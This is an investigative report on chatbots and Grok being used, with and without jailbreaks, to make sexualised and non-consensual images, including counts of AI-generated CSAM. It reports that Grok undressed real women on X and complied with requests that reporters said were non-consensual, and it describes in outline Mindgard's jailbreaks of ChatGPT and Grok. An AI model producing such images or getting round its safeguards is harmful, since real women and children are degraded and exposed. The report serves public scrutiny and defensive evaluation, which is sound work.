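In December 2025 the technology magazine WIRED reported that people were using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises the findings and the companies' replies. One Reddit user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another user replied with the edited picture. In a small number of its own tests, WIRED found that basic requests in English could produce such edits in both chatbots.

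A plain request like this is not strictly a jailbreak. WIRED's tests showed that some of these edits required no special skill, which matters more for ordinary women than a bypass only an expert could find. The tests were too limited to show how often each chatbot complied or whether one was safer than the other.

Google replied that its policies clearly prohibited using its tools for "sexually explicit content" and that it kept improving the tools to reflect those policies. This reply leaves unclear whether a bikini picture counts as explicit.

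OpenAI said that earlier in 2025 it had loosened some guardrails on adult bodies in nonsexual situations. The change avoids blocking harmless swimwear pictures, but it may also have made these edits easier. OpenAI was relying partly on punishing users afterwards. It said that its rules forbade altering someone's likeness without consent, and that it acted against people who made explicit deepfakes, including by banning accounts.

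Neither company announced a specific fix in these replies. After WIRED contacted Reddit, the site removed the request and the edited picture and banned the forum where they had appeared. But people can move to another forum, and Reddit had no control over what the chatbots produced.

In January, US Senator Schiff's office cited the Reddit exchange in its *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The letter also cited the many requests for bikini pictures that Grok was by then receiving on X. It described the Reddit forum as dedicated to evading AI safety measures. That description is probably fair, but WIRED's own tests suggest that the safeguards were sometimes easy to bypass.

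### Mindgard's first report on ChatGPT

Mindgard, a British security startup, sells red-teaming to AI companies. On 1 January 2026, it found that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images of invented and real people despite OpenAI's safeguards. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company told OpenAI about the finding on 28 January and published it on 19 February.

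OpenAI therefore had 22 days between the private warning and publication. Security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing, although they may publish sooner if the company has fixed it or people are exploiting it. Mindgard's timeline doesn't include a date for a fix.

OpenAI later said it had fixed the problem. In June, Mindgard told the BBC that a different approach still worked and shared a new image made with it. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries the BBC's report, describes the earlier finding as a way to make nude deepfakes of real people. That makes it more serious for potential victims than Mindgard's second ChatGPT finding, though the second attracted more attention.

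### The June report and OpenAI's added safeguards

Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale also found that a prompt with no stated subject could lead ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, to produce images of nudity, sexual posing and severe violence that nobody had explicitly requested. The BBC saw some of the images, including one of a young woman tied up, gagged and looking frightened, and another of a dead young woman covered in blood. The people shown were AI-generated adults.

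Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor at Lancaster University, was particularly troubled that the model had chosen this content "of its own volition". The evidence does not show that the model intended this, since an image generator has to fill in whatever a request leaves open. But the result is still worrying, because the first check has little to detect in such a request.

Nightingale believed that the pictures reflected the training data and were connected to real images. This is plausible in general, but it does not mean that any of the women resembled a particular victim, and nobody could establish such a resemblance from the generated picture alone.

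Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and said it received only an automated reply. Its researchers thought OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. When the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company said it had investigated and "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard reported that further small changes still produced concerning content. The BBC understood that OpenAI was continuing to add protections.

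Mindgard has a commercial reason to publicise failures, since alarming results may bring it customers. It also chose which pictures to show the BBC, and did not report how many attempts failed to produce forbidden images. Garraghan's prediction that more testing would have turned up worse images is unconfirmed.

OpenAI's response nevertheless supports the central finding, because the company changed its safeguards and did not say that the pictures were fabricated or that its rules allowed them. Its statement does not show that the change worked, since it gives no failure rate from before or after. OpenAI's own test results, published in September, don't show this either, because they come from a fixed set of requests, whereas Mindgard kept changing its prompt. OpenAI most likely made the original prompt less effective without removing the underlying weakness.

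To find out how much less effective the bypass became, someone would have to run the original prompt and a range of variations many times on the versions from before and after the fix, and count the forbidden images. OpenAI could do this most easily because it can still run the older version. It could also let an outside tester do it, whose results would be more convincing than either company's account.

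Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was not involved in Mindgard's work, described the contest between safeguards and bypasses as "a game of cat and mouse". The contest continued after the June fix. In October, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reported that researchers had bypassed OpenAI's and Google's filters for nude images and that newer models might be even more vulnerable.

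### The same weakness in Grok

In July 2026 Mindgard said the jailbreak it had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok produced images of nude women and bloody body parts from a simple prompt that did not explicitly request them. The images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's, which Garraghan suggested might be due to different training material. He also said people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people.

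Axios tried the prompt itself, and Grok repeatedly refused to make an image. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually produce forbidden content, and it supplied a video of the jailbreak working over the previous weekend. Both accounts could be true. If the prompt worked on 5% of attempts, and each attempt was independent, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be:

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

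If a prompt worked 5% of the time, a reporter who tried it ten times would get only refusals about 60% of the time. If it worked half the time, the chance of ten refusals would be about 0.1%. Axios does not say how many times it tried, but ten straight refusals would be unlikely, with less than a 5% chance, if the prompt worked more than about 26% of the time. The company could also have changed Grok between the two tests, or the result could depend on the account or settings.

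Axios' test is some evidence that the jailbreak was unreliable, but little evidence that Grok was safe. Viewers can also learn little about the risk from Mindgard's video of a successful attempt unless they know how many attempts came before it.

SpaceXAI, the company that now runs Grok, did not respond to Axios' request for comment. It warns in its terms of service that Grok may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or use suggestive language. That warning could cover some nude pictures of fictional adults, which the company's rules do not generally ban. It is a weak defense when the prompt contains no suggestive language, and it would not excuse a sexual deepfake of a real person.

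### From discovery to fix

The dates below show how long the known steps took. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft discovered the problem itself.

| Case | Found | Provider told | Provider's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, sexual images of celebrities | January 2024, by 404 Media | January 2024 | Stronger text filter, reported by 29 January | No retest reported |
| Azure OpenAI, stolen access | July 2024, by Microsoft | Own discovery | First key cancelled in July, lawsuit in December, better filters reported in May 2025 | No retest reported |
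| ChatGPT and Gemini, bikini edits | December 2025, by WIRED | December 2025 | Both cited their rules but announced no specific fix | Reddit banned the forum |
| ChatGPT, sexualised images of real and invented people | 1 January 2026, by Mindgard | 28 January 2026 | OpenAI said it had fixed the problem (date not given) | **Fix failed**, Mindgard said in June |
| ChatGPT, sexual and violent images | By May 2026, by Mindgard | May 2026 | Automated reply, then added safeguards in June | **Fix failed** after small changes, Mindgard said |
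| Grok, sexual and violent images | By July 2026, by Mindgard | Not reported | No comment to Axios | Grok refused Axios, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could work |

Press attention seems to have got faster results than private warnings. Microsoft changed Designer within days of 404 Media's report, whereas Jones was still seeking action after three months. Mindgard got an automated reply in May, and OpenAI took further action after the BBC called. But these cases give a biased picture of how companies handle reports, because when a company fixes a weakness promptly and the researcher is satisfied, there is much less of a story and the public may never hear about it.

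An automated reply also doesn't prove that nobody read the report. Mindgard itself suspected that OpenAI had tried to block the prompt before the BBC became involved. Still, a researcher who hears nothing more can't tell whether the company is working on a fix, and has more reason to go to a journalist. A short reply from a person, with a date for the next update, would take little effort.

Publishing a bypass can pressure a company to fix it, but can also teach others to use it. The BBC withheld Mindgard's prompt for ChatGPT. Malwarebytes, another security company, did not link to Mindgard's account of the bypass, partly because the images might distress readers. The case for withholding details is particularly strong when a fix is incomplete, as Mindgard said OpenAI's was.

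Companies also need to hear about weaknesses in each other's products. Mindgard's jailbreak worked on Grok about a month after OpenAI had publicly responded to it, so a fix in ChatGPT had not protected Grok. Axios does not report whether Mindgard warned SpaceXAI before going public. If researchers privately reported jailbreaks to every major provider at once, the companies could test their own products before the method spread.

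### Kinds of weakness

These safeguards can fail when the rule they enforce doesn't cover a harmful picture. Checks that examine each message separately can miss harm that is visible only across the conversation. A check can also interpret a request differently from the image generator and approve a picture it should have blocked. A fix that blocks only one wording leaves the same weakness open to others.

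The bikini edits seem to stem from a gap in the rule, which a better nudity classifier would not close. OpenAI's June fix seems to have been too specific to one wording, although only OpenAI knows what it changed. Blocking the reported prompt is a sensible emergency measure, since other people may already be copying it. A lasting repair requires finding out why the later checks allowed the picture. The provider can then test the repair on many variations that its engineers did not see while building it, and repeat the test whenever it changes the chat model, the image generator or the checks.

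OpenAI could stop Mindgard's prompt with a broader fix that blocked every request that left the subject of a picture open, but this would also block many harmless requests, including those from people who want to be surprised. A company that announces a fix should therefore report how many harmless requests it now refuses as well as how many forbidden pictures still get through.

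## How Grok came to undress real people at scale

Around New Year 2026, people on X used Grok to undress strangers in pictures on a huge scale. They did it without a jailbreak, by asking in plain words, and Grok posted the pictures where anyone could see them. In July 2026, Mindgard used a jailbreak to get nude images out of Grok.

Late on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw other users asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini and assumed it would refuse, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). Grok made the pictures, and they spread across X. When she objected in public, more people joined in and asked for more explicit ones.

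### How much of it was jailbreaking

Reuters counted public requests to Grok for ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, on Friday 2 January. It found 102 attempts to edit photographs of people to put them in bikinis, and most of the targets were young women. Grok fully complied at least 21 times and partly complied seven more times, sometimes by stripping a woman to her underwear but going no further. It is unclear how many of the other 74 requests Grok refused, because it sometimes failed to respond and most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

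The Guardian reported that a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found some users coaching one another on how to phrase requests to Grok. Nearly three-quarters of the posts asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors. Virginia, which is suing Elon Musk's companies, alleges that users also openly traded jailbreaks and that the companies were slow to respond. But many users got the images they wanted without coaching or jailbreaks, so better protection against jailbreaks would have left most of the problem in place.

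### The design choices behind it

Grok has its own account on X, and anyone can use it by mentioning it in a reply. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person who mentioned Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every use of Grok, including ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image. Grok could edit the photograph in a stranger's post directly, so someone who wanted to undress her did not have to save the photograph and upload it.

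Bouchaud describes the same thing happening to teenagers, most of them apparently girls. They had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for an innocent edit, such as putting them in a ballerina costume. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same picture, and Grok carried those out too.

X knows which account posted a photograph and which account is asking for the edit, so it could have let people use Grok to edit only pictures they had posted themselves. This would have protected Yukari from the strangers replying to her post and given Grok some evidence about consent. It would not have stopped a man who uploaded a colleague's photograph from his own account.

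Grok then published the result as a reply. Onlookers could see that the request had worked and how to make one themselves, and the woman in the photograph could find the picture among her notifications. Older nudification services mostly operated on niche websites or in Telegram channels, and usually took some effort or money to use.

Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* dates the launch of the editing feature to 29 December 2025. Until 8 or 9 January, people could use it through Grok's replies without a paid account.

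Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions its company gives it, may have made matters worse. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia's lawsuit says that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent", told it that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage, and put few limits on sexual content.

When a user asks Grok to undress someone in a photograph, the person pictured suffers if the assumption of good intent is wrong. Either instruction could be sensible for other requests, since people do call adult women girls, and a chatbot that suspects everyone will refuse a lot of harmless requests. The lawsuit's account does not make clear how much these instructions affected the image edits, as opposed to Grok's written answers.

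Unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, Grok was answering strangers underneath women's posts on a social network. That difference is clearer than the one Virginia draws when it argues that most major AI developers designed their products to be incapable of producing sexualised images. Virginia overstates the contrast, since WIRED got bikini edits from ChatGPT and Gemini in December with basic requests.

### From the first reports to the surge

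Reports that Grok was replacing women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie first appeared in May 2025. In August, about four months before the surge, child-safety and civil-society groups warned in a letter that xAI was one small step from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group The Midas Project signed the letter, told Reuters that they had described the image generator as a nudification tool ready to be misused. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit, filed on 1 December 2026, also alleges repeated warnings about weak safeguards.

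On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Musk's posts probably drew people to the feature, but it had launched only two days earlier, so use might have risen quickly anyway.

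### How many sexualised images Grok made

Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. A small Gemini model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 of them supported its main results. By the model's count, 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and most of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud did not filter the images by content, but the collection was not exhaustive, and Bouchaud does not claim that the results apply to other images.

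About 2% of the images, or roughly 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. This group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people who were fully dressed, so the 2% is not the share of images that sexualised children. Bouchaud went through the group by hand and identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, about 0.15% of the whole collection. Some of the children in the wider group looked younger than five.

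Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, examined the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), she identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudified. That would be about 160,000 over the 24 hours.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to classify whether the images were sexual. The journalists also checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women, which would be about 1.8 million of 4.4 million posts.

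The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly over 11 days, and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It judged 12,995 of them sexualised, including 101 of children. To estimate the total, CCDH assumed that the sexualised share was the same among all the images as in the sample:

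estimated total = all images × (sexualised images in sample / images in sample)

The results reported by The Decoder imply that CCDH used a total of about 4,621,000 images, so the calculation is 4,621,000 × 12,995 / 20,000, or about 3.0 million. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X, so the 101 images of children in the sample correspond to about 23,300 on X.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the main figure. If CCDH classified the images correctly, a random sample of this size gives a 95% range of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on far fewer images, and the same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

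The definition of "sexualised" matters more. CCDH counted any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. The 3 million figure therefore does not show how many images were nude or made without consent, or how many people were victims. But a definition based on nudity would have excluded many of the pictures women were complaining about.

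| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests for bikini edits | Review of public requests | 102 requests, at least 21 fully granted |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | AI sorting of 20,000 images | 53% of the images |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudified images | Analysis of images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour |
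| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | AI analysis of 525,000 images, scaled up | At least 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men and children | Random sample of 20,000 images, scaled up | About 3.0 million |

Adding these figures would count many images more than once. The image counts all cover pictures that Grok's account posted on X, and their dates overlap, so one picture from 1 January could be in three of them. The Times estimate also covers only images of women, unlike the CCDH estimate.

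The differences between these figures also don't show whether the problem was growing. Reuters' count equals 612 requests an hour, compared with the 6,700 images an hour that Oh found three days later. But Reuters counted only requests for bikinis, and its ten-minute sample may not represent a whole day. CCDH's estimate averages about 11,400 images an hour, well above Oh's figure, probably at least partly because CCDH used a broad definition.

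The image counts also leave out images people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. The total number of sexual images Grok made is therefore unknown and could be much higher than any estimate.

### The restrictions of January 2026

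On 9 January (8 January in the Times's account), X limited image requests through Grok's public account to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but people who did not pay could still use the "Edit image" button on X and Grok's separate app and website. Virginia complains in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable". Requiring payment may deter casual users, and payment records could help the police identify who made an image, but neither prevents a subscriber from making one.

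On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The biggest improvement may have come earlier, since AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had already fallen from about half to below 10%. The limit to paying users could explain a fall in the number of images, but the smaller share suggests that the company had also changed what Grok would generate, or that the people most interested in these edits had left.

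Conger and colleagues reported that after the new rule took effect, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Removing old images was also slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after a post was removed, people could open the image through its direct web address.

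### What still worked after the announced block

Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, which avoided the problem of consent. In made-up scenarios, they told Grok that the person pictured had not agreed to the edit. According to their report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

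The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The compliance rate had fallen from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could be due to chance. X and xAI did not answer questions about whether they had changed anything. Grok rarely explained a refusal, and across both rounds it described a request as inappropriate only seven times.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. This is consistent with WIRED's December finding that ChatGPT and Gemini would make bikini edits, because here the reporters said outright that the person had not consented. The chatbots did not have to infer this, so the test was unusually easy, and Grok failed it. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so their results do not show whether Grok would have produced those.

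Later reports show that the problem continued, but not how often. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images made with Grok of people who appeared to be minors. Weeks later, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the new safeguards stopped some of the more obvious requests, but that people could still get around them. By 19 March, xAI had limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers on its app and website as well.

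In April, NBC News found dozens of sexual images and videos made with Grok, according to NCOSE (2026), a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. WIRED reported in June that people were still using Grok to make and host sexual deepfakes. By then some users were probably relying on jailbreaks, since the most straightforward requests no longer worked on X. Mindgard used a jailbreak in its July tests, but the tests do not show whether ordinary requests to edit photographs still worked.

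### What Musk and xAI said

Musk's first public reaction, on 2 January, was to post laughing emojis in reply to bikini edits of famous people, including himself. When Reuters asked xAI about sexualised images of children, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies", and it gave the same reply to later questions.

X's safety team responded the next day that X removed illegal content, including CSAM, and permanently suspended the accounts responsible. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that the response contained no apology for how Grok worked. Punishing users could deter some, but Grok could still make the same picture for the next person who asked. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that engagement was the highest in the company's history but did not mention the images.

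On 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. CCDH's 101 images and Bouchaud's 30 do not directly contradict this, because an image can sexualise a child without showing the child naked. Musk was also describing only what he knew, which outsiders could not check.

There was already stronger evidence against the broader impression that Grok had made no such images. A week earlier, WIRED had reported on about 800 pieces of content recovered from Grok's website and app. AI Forensics judged that almost 10% of them showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. Judging age by appearance is uncertain, but the finding called for an investigation rather than a flat denial.

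In July, xAI sued a user, alleging that the user had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into CSAM, according to Maruf in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. Musk's own company now alleges that Grok produced such images, though the lawsuit does not prove that he knew of them in January.

The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, took a more serious tone when Virginia and Oregon sued in November. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had "acted promptly" to tighten Grok's protections. It also said that people who tried to make such material had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

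The claim about circumvention fits the users who traded jailbreaks, but not Reuters' tests, in which Grok made sexualised pictures for people who openly said the subject had not consented. "Promptly" is also generous, since Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between Musk's bikini picture and the end of the day when, according to the Times, X first limited the feature. The company said its protections were designed to refuse "explicit" images of real people, which may not include pictures of them in bikinis.

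xAI also said it notifies the police about users who try to break its safeguards and sends reports of AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC. Harrison Dupré writes that, according to NCMEC, more than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable because they lacked key information.

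## Who is harmed, and how much of the harm comes from chatbots

The source of a fake sexual picture matters for prevention because better safeguards in Grok or ChatGPT can stop only the pictures that people would have made with those chatbots. The person shown may not care whether the picture came from a chatbot, a nudification app or a model on someone's laptop.

### What happens to the people depicted

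For *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (2021), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand who had experienced image-based sexual abuse, which includes taking, sharing or faking sexual images without consent. Many described a sharp break between their lives before and after the abuse. Some withdrew from friends or social media, and many feared the images would turn up again. Interviews like these are useful for understanding the harm but can't show how common each effect is. The study also predates today's image generators and included genuine photographs, so it doesn't establish that a fake made with a chatbot does equal damage.

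Some victims of fakes have publicly described similar effects. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub wrote in HuffPost in 2018 about a pornographic video that put her face on another woman's body and spread across India. She went to hospital with heart palpitations, and strangers messaged her asking what she charged for sex. Afterwards she was much more cautious about what she posted, which affects a political journalist's work as well as her private life. Diane Rwigara, who tried to run for president of Rwanda in 2017, called the fake nudes of her "one of many tactics that has been used to silence me". Those pictures came from ordinary editing software, so this kind of abuse is older than AI, but it used to take some skill.

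At school, the victim often knows the person responsible. In 2023, police in a town in southern Spain investigated fake nudes of at least 20 girls aged 11 to 17. Local boys had made them with ClothOff, a nudification website. The same year, students at Westfield High School in New Jersey used ClothOff on photographs from their classmates' social media. A girl targeted this way may have to sit in class with the boy who made the picture and with others who have seen it. In IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026), Rani Govender of the British children's charity NSPCC says that children who call its helpline about fakes are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn.

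*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that British authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media or share them only in private groups. This could keep photographs from strangers, but not from classmates or relatives who already have them. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

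AI has also changed sexual blackmail. Blackmailers used to have little to threaten a child with if the child refused to send a nude picture. NCMEC has now seen cases in which the child refused and the offender made an explicit picture with AI, then used it to demand real ones.

NCMEC received 137 reports a day of sexual blackmail for money in 2025, up 37% on the year before, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have taken their own lives after becoming victims. In many of these cases, the offender tricked a boy into sending a real picture. NCMEC doesn't say how many involved AI, so its figures don't show how much AI has added to the harm.

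### What surveys find

Surveys can reach victims who never reported the abuse. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, asked more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about sexual deepfakes. About 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such material.

Rates among young people may be higher. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. One in 17, or only about 70 people, said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight knew someone it had happened to. The second figure can't be used as a victimisation rate, because a whole class may know the same girl.

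UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. UNICEF extrapolated this figure from household surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds. In the worst-affected countries, the rate was about one child in 25.

These surveys used different questions and age groups, so the gap between 2.2% and one in 17 does not show that the problem grew. The surveys probably also miss some victims, since a person may never learn that a fake of them exists. Most victims can't tell which tool someone used, so surveys are a poor guide to the share of fakes that come from chatbots.

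### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts images that its analysts have examined and judged illegal. According to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), it found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, which is 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025 and almost three times as many per month.

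But 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 were from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, all but 13 of them still images. In 2025, IWF found 4,586 images and 3,443 videos, so images fell by about a third while videos rose more than 260-fold. The half-year figure for images in 2026 is still below the full-year figure for 2024. IWF's analysts think some people may have switched from images to video as downloadable video models improved.

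The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public sends them, as IWF acknowledges. They depend, too, on whether analysts can tell that an image is AI-generated. Analysts look for signs such as obvious mistakes in a picture, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), and better image generators make fewer such mistakes. The totals are therefore likely to be too low, and the undercount could grow even as the published numbers rise.

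AI-generated pictures made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF acted on in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated pictures.

Children's own reports show the same trend as the 2026 image count. Report Remove, a service that IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets British children ask for sexual pictures of themselves to be blocked. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports included pictures the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal images, but not that AI had made them. The count relies on the child's belief and includes any kind of digital editing. Children have been able to tick the "faked" option only since 2025, so some of the rise may come from more of them using it.

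### Why NCMEC's total was misleading

NCMEC's reporting system, the CyberTipline, received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports did not involve anyone making an image.

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | More than 12,000 |
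| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a written request | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no written request included | More than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Link to AI stated, but its role unclear | More than 133,000 |

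Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains how Amazon's scans of its training data became a news story about AI-generated abuse. Amazon had been scanning the material it collected to train its models for known CSAM. NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. The New York Times then described a flood of AI-generated images. Six months later, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

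Some of the files were probably not CSAM either, because Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold that produced many false matches. Its reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so the police could not act on them. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon was checking for CSAM as a precaution against generating it, but the number of reports made the company look like the largest source. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon said it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM.

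NCMEC has since removed Amazon's reports from its headline figure. NCMEC's *Generative AI*, a later version of the same page, gives "more than 400,000" reports for 2025. The research institute Childlight used that figure to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% in two years, which IBTimes UK reported in *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). Including Amazon's reports, the rise would be about 31,800%. Counting only the 182,000 reports in 2025 about people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM, the rise would be about 3,800%, though this compares one kind of report in 2025 with all kinds in 2023.

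A rise in reports can mean that more people are abusing AI, more companies are looking for abuse, or companies are ticking a new box more often. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) also points out that a count of reports is not a count of victims or images. One person who uploads the same photograph to three services could produce three reports.

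The images and videos themselves provide firmer evidence. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 of them as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted material had marked only about 11,000. So the companies' reports exaggerated the problem in one way, but also understated it by marking too few files as AI-generated.

### How much comes from chatbots

OpenAI filed 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, second only to Amazon. If they are all among the 485,000 AI-linked reports for that period, OpenAI filed about 71% of the 105,000 that did not come from Amazon. That share does not mean that ChatGPT makes most AI-generated CSAM.

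That would repeat the mistake about Amazon, because OpenAI reports uploads and attempts, including blocked attempts, as well as finished pictures. The count also leaves out nudification sites that don't report and people running downloaded models at home, who have no provider to report them. The figures show that many people bring abusive material or requests to mainstream products, but not how often those people get what they want.

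IWF sees more of the finished material, and its analysts mostly describe other tools. Many of the images they find come from people with powerful computers who have spent months learning complicated methods. New downloadable video models became popular with offenders as soon as they appeared in 2025. The analysts also found companion chatbots that simulate child characters and can generate illegal pictures during conversations. Some members of the public had reached these chatbots through advertisements on mainstream social media. Safeguards in ChatGPT or Gemini would not affect them.

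Using a nudification app takes no such skill. ClothOff's customers upload a photograph and pay for credits. By July 2025, ClothOff's owner had at least ten similar services and an annual budget of about €3 million. ClothOff's site was at that point getting between hundreds of thousands and several million views a month. The company said its software could not process pictures of minors, which is hard to believe given the cases in Spain and New Jersey. ClothOff also lets other websites build its technology into their products, so closing one site may leave the same software running elsewhere.

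No source gives each kind of tool's share of all sexual fakes. Downloaded models probably produce most of the most severe CSAM, while apps like ClothOff feature in the best-known school cases. But in January 2026 Grok made so many pictures of adult women in bikinis or underwear that for a few weeks it may have produced more of them than all other tools.

### Would blocked users go elsewhere?

One argument against strict chatbot safeguards is that they only move users to worse services. The history of the app DeepNude gives this some support. Its makers withdrew it in June 2019, within days of its release, but copies survived. The next month, someone launched a free Telegram bot that did much the same thing, and its main channel grew to more than 45,000 members. A user whose request Grok refuses today can find a nudification site that will remove all the clothing, keep no useful records and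 perhaps store the photograph.

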